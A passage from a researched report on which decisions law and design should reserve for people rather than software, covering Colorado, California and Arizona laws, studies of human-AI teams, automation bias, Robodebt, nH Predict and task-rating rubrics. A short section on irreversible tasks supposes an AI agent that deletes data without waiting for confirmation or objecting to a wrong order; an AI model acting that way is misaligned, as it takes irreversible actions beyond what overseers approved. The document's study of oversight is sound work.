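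Colorado's SB 26-189, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a much lower threshold. It applies when software "materially influences" a consequential decision. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026), this means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, stresses that a company can't escape the law by having a person review every output.

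The two states could therefore treat the same loan refusal differently. If a loan analyst understands a credit score, weighs it against the rest of the application and is free to disregard it, California's regulations would not count this as automated decision-making. Colorado's law would still apply because the score had some influence. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the thresholds as vastly different. Companies in California have a reason to put a competent person in charge of the decision, while an applicant who is refused in Colorado can have a second person review it.

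That second look doesn't reserve the decision for a human, because the applicant has to request it and the company must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to Duane Morris (2026), another law firm, the law requires the reviewer to have training, authority to overturn the decision, and enough information about how the system works. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

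Colorado officials published draft rules in August that would judge whether human review is commercially reasonable partly by how much harm the decision does and whether it can be reversed. The draft presumed that review is reasonable when someone suffers a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. It also barred the reviewer from using automated decision tools. The state adopted final rules in November. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that they specify when companies can decline a request for review.

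Colorado can't enforce the law yet. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's earlier AI law, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case, its first such move against a state AI law, according to a National Law Review article. Proskauer (2026) quotes the court's order of 27 April 2026, which bars enforcement of the earlier law and any replacement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to request the injunction, but might not do so.

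None of these American laws would help the woman with the housing allowance. SB 947 protects employees, and California's privacy rules apply to businesses. Colorado's law lists public benefits among its subjects, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the state's view that the law does not apply to state and local governments. She would have to rely on older law, such as Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), in which the US Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency stops welfare payments.

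### Medical denials

Some states reserve one kind of decision for one profession. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial of care made on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use "independent medical judgment" and may not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". This covers advice from a junior colleague as well as from a program, so the law is mainly about who is responsible for the denial. Under California's SB 1120, a 2024 law that deals specifically with software, an AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on these grounds.

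Both laws restrict automated denials but let insurers automate approvals. This fits the earlier argument about irreversible losses, since an insurer can pay for an unnecessary scan more easily than a patient can recover from a late diagnosis.

### The laws against the five criteria

The table compares the laws. "Indirect" means a law uses something related to the criterion without naming it, and a dash means the criterion plays no direct part.

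| Law | Degree of automation | Uncertainty or ambiguity | Complexity | Value conflict | Disagreement | Stakes and reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Fully automated | Indirect: margin of assessment | – | Indirect: discretion | – | – |
| German tax and social law | Fully automated | Possible reason to use an official | Possible reason to use an official | – | – | – |
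| GDPR, Article 22 | "Solely" automated | – | – | – | – | Legal or similar effect |
| UK Act of 2025 | No meaningful human involvement | – | – | – | – | Legal or similar effect |
| EU AI Act | Minor tasks exempt | – | – | – | – | Listed uses; reversibility when adding to the list |
| Canada's directive | Makes or assists decisions | – | Indirect: algorithm hard to explain | Indirect: judgement or discretion | Indirect: scrutiny and lawsuits | Four levels, including reversibility |
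| California SB 947 | "Solely" or "primarily" | Indirect: corroboration | – | – | Indirect: union agreements | Discipline and dismissal |
| California privacy rules | Replaces or substantially replaces | – | – | – | – | Listed significant decisions |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | "Materially influences" | – | – | – | – | Consequential decisions; harm and reversibility in the draft rules |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Relying "solely" on advice | Indirect: medical judgement | – | – | – | Denials of care |

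Every law here takes the degree of automation into account in some way, and every law outside Germany also considers the stakes. None names value conflict or treats the complexity of the task as a separate criterion, so lawmakers have mostly left out the criteria that philosophers and management researchers discuss most.

### Why lawmakers prefer stakes and automation

A company can usually tell before it buys a program whether it will use the program to fire people, and it can keep records of who opened a file and when. A rule that reserved "complex" decisions for humans would be much harder to follow, because researchers do not agree on how to combine the different kinds of complexity, and a company might learn only in court that its decisions had been complex enough for the rule to apply. A rule about value conflict would be both too vague and too broad, since nearly every decision about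 public money involves a conflict between values.

Legislatures also have less need to mention value conflict, because they can write into the rule how officials should weigh two values, or grant discretion if they don't know how they want the values weighed. Only Germany limits automation where the law grants discretion.

Even the terms lawmakers chose have caused disputes. Colorado's officials promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that nobody has defined those words and that they would not bind the state later. At a hearing in October, speakers disagreed about when software "materially influences" a decision. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of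 Debate* (2026) reports that some wanted to know what evidence would show that a person had decided independently.

Under Colorado's October draft, officials would presume that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the tool's score or recommendation and the decision matched it. The company would have to prove otherwise, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

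A match is weak evidence in a single case. Suppose a manager and a tool each get 90% of yes-or-no decisions right, and their mistakes are independent. Even if the manager ignores the tool, they will agree in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of cases. Twenty matches in a row would occur only about 2% of the time, so a long record is far more informative, provided they do not both stumble on the same hard cases. The finding in the SCHUFA case that poor scores nearly always led to refusals was evidence of this kind. But an applicant who has seen only her own refusal can't produce such a record, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the company.

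The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also have required companies to keep better track of their software's role in decisions. A company that could not explain how its software had influenced an adverse decision would have failed to comply.

### What these tests miss

Laws that rely on easily proven tests can reserve the wrong decisions for humans. Most of these laws apply to decisions about one individual at a time, but the value judgement in a benefits program often lies in choosing the threshold for stopping payments. That threshold affects every tenant, yet Article 22 and the American laws don't require an official or a council to choose it. An agency could have a conscientious reviewer check each tenant's case and still use the software's default threshold. Section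 35a does somewhat better because it allows automation only under a legal provision, so somebody with the power to make law has to approve automation for each type of act.

The laws also apply equally to confident and doubtful predictions. Article 22 applies in the same way whether a program is 51% or 99% sure that the deposits were wages. SB 947 is a partial exception, since an employer has to drop a result that nobody can corroborate. When the people affected disagree about what a program should do, these laws mostly let each person contest their own result. A tenant can contest the decision to stop her allowance, but she gets no say in whether the program should favour tenants or taxpayers.

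Another weakness of testing how much of a decision was automated is that an organisation can pass the test by adding a person to the process. California's three-part definition and Colorado's standards for reviewers are meant to prevent this, but they can work only if reviewers exercise real judgement.

Lawmakers could combine a firm test with an open one to recover some of what is lost. Stakes would determine which programs the law covers, so that companies and agencies know whether it applies to them. Within those programs, an official would have to take over a case whenever there was reason to, as in German tax law. A few fixed triggers would also require an official to take over, so that the agency couldn't avoid doing so by never finding a reason. The free-text field is an inexpensive trigger of this kind, because it lets the taxpayer decide that her case is unusual. If the woman with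 the three deposits had such a field, she could write "loans from my sister", and an officer would have to read her file before anyone stopped her rent money.

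## Does human review improve the decision?

Having an officer read the woman's file helps her only if the officer notices what the program missed and acts on it. If the officer approves whatever the program proposes, the review only delays the loss of her allowance by a few days. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on decisions made with AI advice, and on average, adding a person does not improve a good program's decisions.

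### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone and the two did together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

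People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is strict because it relies on knowing afterwards which did better, while an agency may have to guess in advance. If a law requires a person to decide anyway, the comparison with people alone is more relevant.

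The results also depended on the task. In decision tasks, which involve choosing from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did somewhat better than either alone (g = 0.19). The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, as it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Stopping an allowance is a decision task, and writing the letter that explains it is a creation task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people and AI can each do the parts of a creation task that suit them, whereas in most of the decision experiments the AI made a complete decision and a person then accepted or rejected it.

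It mattered even more who was better at the task. One team of researchers used the same experimental design, and an AI of the same accuracy, for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The other experiments showed the same pattern. Where people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding people made the results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. This is a problem for agencies, which usually buy a program because it does better than their staff.

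### Newer models

Most of the systems in those experiments were older than today's language models. In a follow-up on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and her colleagues checked only small samples of that work. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies and reach the same conclusion.

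The follow-up suggests that dividing the work could help, since results were better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. This finding was exploratory and may reflect other features of the experiments.

Individual studies show that an AI tool can make people more accurate and still be more accurate alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on questions about skin diseases. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But the published counts imply that the assistant was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

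Earlier trials with GPT-4 had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which access to the model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer.

Human review does sometimes improve the decision. In a question-answering contest described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AIs answered 81.7% of questions correctly. The people alone answered just over a third correctly, and always picking the team's best AI for each question would have yielded about three quarters. However, only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AIs' suggestions, so the people helped mostly by choosing between two AIs. An officer usually sees the output of only one.

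Newer models have therefore changed the findings less than one might expect. People still usually make better decisions with AI advice, but they seldom improve on the decisions of an AI that outperforms them.

### How reviewers come to miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research that explains it as a problem of attention. In the benefits office, it might happen like this:

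1. The officer sees "probably wages" before she opens the file.
2. She looks at the facts that the program highlighted, which are the dates and amounts of the deposits.
3. These facts fit the program's conclusion, because the program based its conclusion on them.
4. She has other work to do, so she approves the order without reading the sister's letter.

An officer can also miss a problem because the program raised no alarm. Researchers call this an error of omission, and they call following wrong advice an error of commission.

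*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. They were right to switch in 29 cases and wrong in 38. Wrong switches were therefore rare, but overall, switching added nine more errors than it corrected.

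Reviewers also pass on an AI's biases. In an experiment published by the European Commission, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice, and they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices, but their own biases still affected the results, and EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 528 people who screened résumés. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the candidates were equally qualified but had names and other details that suggested different races, and people's choices mirrored the bias in the simulated AI's recommendations.

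Even a careful reviewer needs enough time to check a case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant had not responded. Court attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements, and a case averages 55 pages. The court rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, although the researchers found serious defects in six, such as a debt too old to sue over. No AI was involved in these decisions, so human review can be a formality even when there is no AI recommendation to defer to.

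The number of cases also limits which ones people can review. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes an English local authority that used software to find elderly people at risk of falling. The project team considered having a care worker check the case notes of everyone on the resulting list. But checking everyone the software had classified as low risk was impractical, so an elderly person wrongly left off the list would not have received the phone call offering help.

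Reviewers can also lose skill. If a program is wrong in 1% of cases and an officer reviews twenty files a day, she will see about one error a week. She gets little practice at spotting errors, and less than before at deciding cases herself. When an unusual case arrives, she may no longer remember how the rules on family loans work.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some require that a person be free to overrule the algorithm, and others demand "meaningful" oversight but differ on what that involves. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms, which most evidence suggests they cannot do reliably.

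People who can overrule an algorithm don't always use that power well. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges, by contrast, often reject an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant and jail people who could have gone home. They have also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. Green thinks people struggle with this partly because judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

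Green's other objection is that requiring human oversight makes bad algorithms easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing provided it did not determine the sentence, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and changing them raises the concerns that led the court to limit its use.

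Oversight also shifts blame from the people who set up a system to the people who review its output. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the software. Similarly, a benefits officer who clicks "approve" is easier to discipline than the executive who gave her four minutes per file.

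Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show evidence that any planned human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. He says officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent corrections should improve it or stop using it.

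That last demand goes too far. A program may be excellent at ordinary cases and fail in a few that people can easily recognise, such as by mistaking a flood grant for wages. An agency could sensibly keep such a program and have officers correct those cases. Green cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But he is right on his main point, that an agency relying on human review as a safeguard should have to show that the review works.

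### When the overseer has different values

A reviewer can also get the facts right and still undermine the policy. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the people who choose an algorithm to serve a public goal from the caseworkers who make the final decisions. For example, an employment service might want to help groups that have long been shut out of work, while a caseworker might prefer to spend the training money on whoever will find a job soonest.

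One simulation study used a standard dataset on house prices as a stand-in for high-stakes decisions. It trained a program to balance accuracy against two fairness goals, then tested which other sets of priorities would have produced nearly the same decisions. A wide range of priorities led to decisions that differed from the original ones in no more than 1% of cases. An overseer who changes one decision in a hundred could therefore be pursuing quite different values from the program's. The study does not show how often real caseworkers do this.

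Even a few changes by a reviewer can matter a lot, as the benefits office's threshold for stopping payments shows. Suppose the office has set the threshold at 90%, but an officer who worries less about wrongful stops would prefer 75%. If 1% of claims fall between the two, she will overrule the program only on those claims, but on all of them she will have replaced the office's policy with her own.

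Such an officer may have good reasons, since she can learn facts missing from the program's data and may see harm that the policymakers overlooked. But the same freedom also lets her act on prejudice, and nobody elected her to set the threshold. Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend telling caseworkers what values the policy is meant to serve and, when a caseworker often departs from the program's advice, looking into why.

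### Robodebt and nH Predict

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most human checks. The government had long compared welfare and tax records, and staff investigated discrepancies, for example by asking employers for pay records. In 2015, the government began to automate this work and made recipients responsible for explaining discrepancies, often with payslips that were years old. If they didn't, the system could spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

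The method was simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. Suppose a man earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging his income over the year makes it look as if he earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so he appears to have hidden 13,000 dollars during the thirteen fortnights in which he earned nothing.

The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. An officer who phoned the man's employer would have seen the mistake, but one ordered to accept averages would have approved the same debt. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging did not fit the law. Tribunal members later caught the error too and rejected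 debts based on averaging, but they could cancel only one debt at a time. The officials who could have stopped the scheme did not listen, and the department kept using the method.

Staff stayed nominally in charge when naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The company said the program was only a guide and did not make coverage decisions. However, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the medical news outlet STAT in 2023 that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

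Under such a target, an employee who thinks a patient can't yet climb the stairs at home has to choose between extending the patient's stay and keeping her own job. If managers applied the target to an employee's average, she could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

The number of patients who lost care they needed is harder to establish. A lawsuit filed in 2023 alleges an error rate of 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. But only about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the complaint, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, though the program may not have been the only cause.

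Much of Robodebt would have violated a law requiring only that a person make the final decision, but nH Predict would not have.

### Conditions for effective review

Defenders of human review reply that these failures come from how particular reviews were set up. Vaccaro and colleagues do not think their results show that combining people and AI is a bad idea, and they call for research on better ways to do it. European data protection regulators say that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change a decision and must consider all the available data. Researchers and regulators have proposed several such conditions, some better supported by evidence than others.

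One proposal is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. Green cites studies in which this helped. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still followed some bad advice. Among cases where the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 when they judged that none of the assistant's sources supported its advice, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. The study had no group that saw the advice from the start, so it can't show how much answering first protected them. Answering first does provide a record of how often the advice changes someone's mind, and in which direction. But it also means doing the whole job twice, which removes much of the saving from the program.

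Some evidence suggests that reviewers need enough time. Worledge and colleagues' trained annotators took about 14 minutes per case, compared with the court's four. In their experiment, law students with up to ten minutes, a checklist and no AI rejected 73% of the cases with the most serious defects, though the checklist may have helped as much as the time did. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not change how often people wrongly gave in to the AI, but when they did, their estimates seemed further off under time pressure.

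Reviewers also need information that the program did not select. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that quoted the court filings and let users open the original page. Law students who used it were about 5 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. The gains were greatest where someone had to search many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. The students also did slightly better than the assistant alone on most requirements, though this difference could be due to chance. Judging whether a medical article supports a diagnosis is harder than checking a quoted date, which may be why sources misled some of the physicians. Quotations also can't supply a fact that is missing from the file, so the benefits officer may need to phone the sister.

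Reviewers need authority to overrule the program, as nH Predict shows, but the American judges had it and often used it badly. Reviewers also need protection from targets that penalize them for disagreeing with the program. An office could still ask officers for reasons when they overrule the program, but asking only then gives them an incentive to agree. Asking for a short reason either way would be fairer.

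Finally, an agency can measure how often reviewers overrule the program. Some official guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. But the override rate is of little use unless the agency also knows who was right. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and two officers each review them all and overrule 60. The first officer corrects 50 errors and reverses 10 correct decisions, which leaves 60 errors. The second corrects 10 errors and reverses 50 correct decisions, which leaves 140. An officer who overruled nothing would have left 100 errors, fewer than the second officer did.

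To tell these officers apart, the office has to find out what the right decisions were. It can investigate a random sample of files, track the outcomes of appeals, and put test files with known errors in the queue. A later section covers how the office chooses which real cases reach the officer.

These methods work only for questions of fact. When an officer weighs a tenant's home against public money, the office can check only whether she followed the published policy, listened to the tenant and gave reasons. If officers introduce more errors than they correct, the office should change how they work or stop telling tenants that review protects them.

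## How can a designer rate a task against these criteria?

Careful review takes time, so an office has to decide which parts of its work need its officers, preferably before it buys a program. A designer can do this in five steps: split the work into tasks and stages, rate each one against the criteria, combine the ratings, choose a division of labour, and repeat the exercise when the system or its setting changes. Combining the ratings takes judgment, because two sensible methods can give opposite answers even when everyone agrees on the ratings.

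### Splitting the work

"Dealing with suspected overpayments" is too broad to rate. The job includes fetching bank records, estimating whether deposits are wages, setting the threshold for stopping payments, stopping or continuing one woman's allowance, and writing to tell her. A single rating would hide that fetching records is simple, while setting the threshold involves a value conflict and affects every tenant.

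The people who do the work usually know which decisions it involves. Irons and colleagues interviewed four experts who crystallise proteins, twelve who annotate genomes and eight who digitise collections of biological specimens. The researchers used cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods for finding out where experts make decisions, what makes those decisions hard and how the experts handle them. They split each kind of work into three tasks. They warn that the method concentrates on mentally demanding work and may miss easier tasks that would suit automation.

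A list of tasks should also cover what happens before anyone opens a file and after they close it. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from the MIT research centre CISR, divides a decision into framing, acting and learning. Framing means defining the problem, the limits and what counts as success. Learning means watching the outcomes, answering for them and changing the system. In the benefits office, setting the threshold is part of framing, and studying successful appeals is part of learning. The office could reserve both for people and let a program handle many of the files.

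### A rubric with eighteen criteria

Irons and colleagues built a scoring rubric with 18 criteria. Eight describe the task, such as its three kinds of complexity and how much it depends on unwritten knowledge. Six concern the workers and the risks, and four the reasons for considering AI, such as a need to do the work faster.

An answer earns 0 points if it favours automation, 2 if it favours keeping a person involved, and 4 if it favours back-and-forth collaboration. The designer multiplies each answer's points by a weight from 1 to 3 and adds up the results. A "yes" to high stakes, for example, earns 2 × 3 = 6 points.

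The table compares the totals Irons and colleagues printed for their nine tasks with a recount based on their printed answers and weights. The recount treats every task as a decision except photographing specimens and transcribing labels.

| Task | High stakes? | Printed total | Recount | Recommended mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph specimens | Yes | 16 | 12 | Automation |
| Spot protein crystals | No | 24 | 12 | Augmentation |
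| Transcribe specimen labels | Yes | 25 | 18 | Augmentation |
| Check the transcribed labels | Yes | 29 | 20 | Augmentation |
| Choose the first crystallisation conditions | No | 30 | 18 | Augmentation |
| Check genome annotations | No | 30 | 22 | Augmentation |
| Choose follow-up crystallisation conditions | No | 35 | 23 | Collaboration |
| Find genes in a sequence | No | 35 | 25 | Collaboration |
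| Work out what the genes do | No | 35 | 28 | Collaboration |

None of the printed totals matches the published rules. Photographing specimens earns 2 points for its number of steps, 2 for the links between them, 6 for high stakes and 2 for the need to stay accurate. That makes 12, but the printed total is 16. The other totals are 7 to 12 points too high. Giving points for "no" answers about workload, scale and efficiency would not explain the differences, because finding genes and checking annotations have the same answers to those questions, but their totals are too high by 10 and 8 points.

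The mistake matters because Irons and colleagues had no fixed cut-offs and relied on clusters in the totals. They found one task at 16, five between 24 and 30, and three at 35. In the recount, photographing specimens ties with spotting crystals, and the other seven totals run from 18 to 28 with no gap larger than 3. A designer can't tell from those totals where augmentation should end and collaboration begin.

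The ratings are also uncertain. Two researchers rated each task and gave opposite answers on about 20% of the scores. On another 15%, one chose "medium" and the other "low" or "high". They settled the opposite answers by discussion and averaged the rest. These raters had worked on the rubric together, so people who only read the instructions might disagree more. One disagreement about stakes moves a total by 6 points, which is more than the gap between the highest printed total for augmentation and the totals for collaboration.

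Stakes are tied for the highest weight in the rubric, yet the interviews did not specifically cover risks or ethics, so the researchers answered those questions from whatever had come up. They describe the rubric as a first step and suggest that its main use may be to show developers what they need to find out. It serves that purpose well, but the totals are much less useful.

### Adding points and using vetoes

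Photographing specimens has the lowest printed total even though the researchers rated it high-stakes. The work is routine and predictable, so it scores zero on most criteria, and its 6 points for stakes are too few to offset that. Under the published rules, stakes can contribute at most 6 of the 48 possible points. All three tasks that scored 35, and so supposedly need the closest human involvement, are low-stakes. As with Canada's impact questionnaire, adding up the answers can make a task that is convenient to automate look safe to automate.

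Automation may still be the right choice here, because a curator can see at a glance that a photograph is blurred and take another. It would be the wrong choice if the machine might break the only specimen of its kind while positioning it. The rubric has no question about reversibility, so both cases get the same score. Irons and colleagues are considering a further criterion about how people handle errors, which might distinguish the two cases.

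With a veto, by contrast, one answer rules out automation, whatever the others are. Irons and colleagues write that a social or ethical reason to keep a person involved may rule out full automation regardless of everything else, but such a reason adds only 4 points in their rubric.

Suppose a designer rates the decision to stop a housing allowance in an office where most files are short and similar. These answers are invented.

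| Criterion | Answer | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task involve a decision? | Yes | 2 |
| Uncertainty from missing information | Medium | 2 |
| High stakes? | Yes | 6 |
| Need to stay accurate? | Yes | 2 |
| The other fourteen criteria | No points for a human | 0 |
| Total | | 12 |

The total equals the recounted total for photographing specimens, so a designer using the additive method would automate the task. A designer who applied a veto on high stakes to the same ratings would instead require an officer to make the final choice.

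A larger weight on stakes could reconcile them. Suppose the office automates every task that scores below 20, which is midway between the two lowest printed totals. The weight on stakes would have to rise from 3 to 10 for a "yes" to guarantee a score of at least 20, and a "yes" would then effectively veto automation.

Vetoes have their own problem, which is that they quickly reserve too much. If any answer in favour of a human counted as a veto, people would have to stay involved in all nine science tasks, because every one of them needs to stay accurate. Mistaken ratings add to this. If a designer uses five vetoes, and raters wrongly trigger each one 10% of the time, they will block

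1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

of the tasks that ought to pass, assuming the mistakes are independent. A veto on stakes alone would also keep officers in charge where a program makes fewer mistakes, which the expected-loss rule shows to be costly.

A designer can instead treat a few questions as pass-or-fail and the rest as reasons for care. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, offers a short questionnaire of this kind. It marks three questions as "critical": whether anyone can measure how well the system meets its goal, whether its behaviour has well-defined limits, and whether anyone can detect unintended side effects. Having plenty of good data is only "recommended". The guide advises "caution" if the task requires inferring causes or explaining decisions, or if the environment changes suddenly.

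The benefits office would fail a critical question if it never found out what happened to tenants after it stopped their payments. Scoring well on other questions wouldn't make up for this, because the office still wouldn't know how many tenants had lost their flats. It could fix the problem by following up a sample of them. The guide predates the spread of language models, and its claim that AI systems have no common sense now looks too strong. But even if a language model can interpret a vague goal, the office still has to measure whether it met that goal.

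Caetano and colleagues also warn that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk wherever an assessment leaves room for discretion. A gate strengthens that incentive because changing one answer is enough to get a project approved. Someone whose budget does not depend on the savings should therefore rate the stakes and write down the reasons.

### A grid of ambiguity and risk

MIT CISR reduces the criteria to two, ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how unclear the answer remains given the data. Risk is how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to reverse.

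| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate, with a person watching for patterns | Consequential: the AI acts within limits that people set, and people handle exceptions |
| High ambiguity | Exploratory: people try out AI and judge what it produces | Strategic: people lead, and the AI supplies analysis |

One NZ, a telecommunications company in New Zealand, lets AI agents change a customer's plan, although mistakes could be costly, because its leaders set clear limits. One limit was that the company could never get a price wrong. But its agent that analyses the network's power use only makes recommendations, because managers have to trade reliability against cost and customers' experience.

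In the grid, high risk therefore leads to human leadership only when the task is also ambiguous. This fits the earlier finding that high stakes alone favour whichever decision-maker errs less. The grid is also quick to use, and two people who disagree about a task can see at once which of the two ratings they disagree on.

The grid has weaknesses for public decisions. It uses "ambiguity" for both doubtful facts and contested goals. MIT CISR describes risk as financial, operational and reputational harm, which falls mainly on the company. If a benefits agency wrongly stops a tenant's payments and the tenant never appeals, the agency suffers very little harm, so it could honestly rate the decision low-risk. The grid also has no place for disagreement among stakeholders.

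The evidence for the grid comes from 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The interviews show how managers think about dividing decisions, but not whether companies that use the grid make better decisions.

### Verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind list eleven characteristics of a task but do not combine them into a score. Complexity, uncertainty and criticality (their word for stakes) are familiar. Duration, cost, resources and constraints are practical matters. Contextuality is how much background information, some of it sensitive, the task requires. The other three, verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity, fill most of the gaps in the rubric and the grid.

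Sending an email is less reversible than drafting one, and deleting a database is less reversible than flagging an entry in it. A designer can split a task just before the step that nobody can undo, and let an agent prepare everything up to that point without needing permission.

They recommend "steeper authority gradients" for irreversible tasks, meaning a larger gap in authority between whoever gives an order and whoever carries it out. But they also describe how steep gradients have led to errors in medicine, partly because junior staff did not dare to object. An AI agent trained to follow instructions may also fail to object. Before it deletes anything, it should wait for someone to confirm the order and be able to report that the order looks wrong.

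Subjectivity is how much success depends on preference rather than fact. Tomašev and colleagues expect highly subjective tasks, such as designing an attractive logo, to need a person who specifies the values and gives repeated feedback. It also matters whose preference is involved. A shop owner can choose her own logo, but an officer's personal preference for a threshold should not determine how many tenants lose their allowances.

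The table applies the three characteristics to the benefits office.

| Task | Can anyone check the result? | Can anyone undo it? | Fact or preference? | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch bank records | Yes | Mostly, but not a leak | Fact | Automation |
| Estimate whether deposits are wages | Sometimes | Yes, until someone acts on it | Fact | Automation, with checks on a random sample |
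| Set the threshold for stopping payments | No | Only for later cases | Preference | People decide, using a program's forecasts |
| Continue an allowance | Sometimes | Yes, at the next review | Fact, once the threshold is set | Automation |
| Stop an allowance | Sometimes | Not after the tenant has lost her flat | Fact, once the threshold is set | Recommendation |
| Write the letter | Yes | Until the office posts it | Mostly fact | Approval |

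Recommendation suits the decision to stop an allowance better than approval does, because the officer may need to phone the tenant's sister. Approval is enough for the letter, because everything that matters is on the page.

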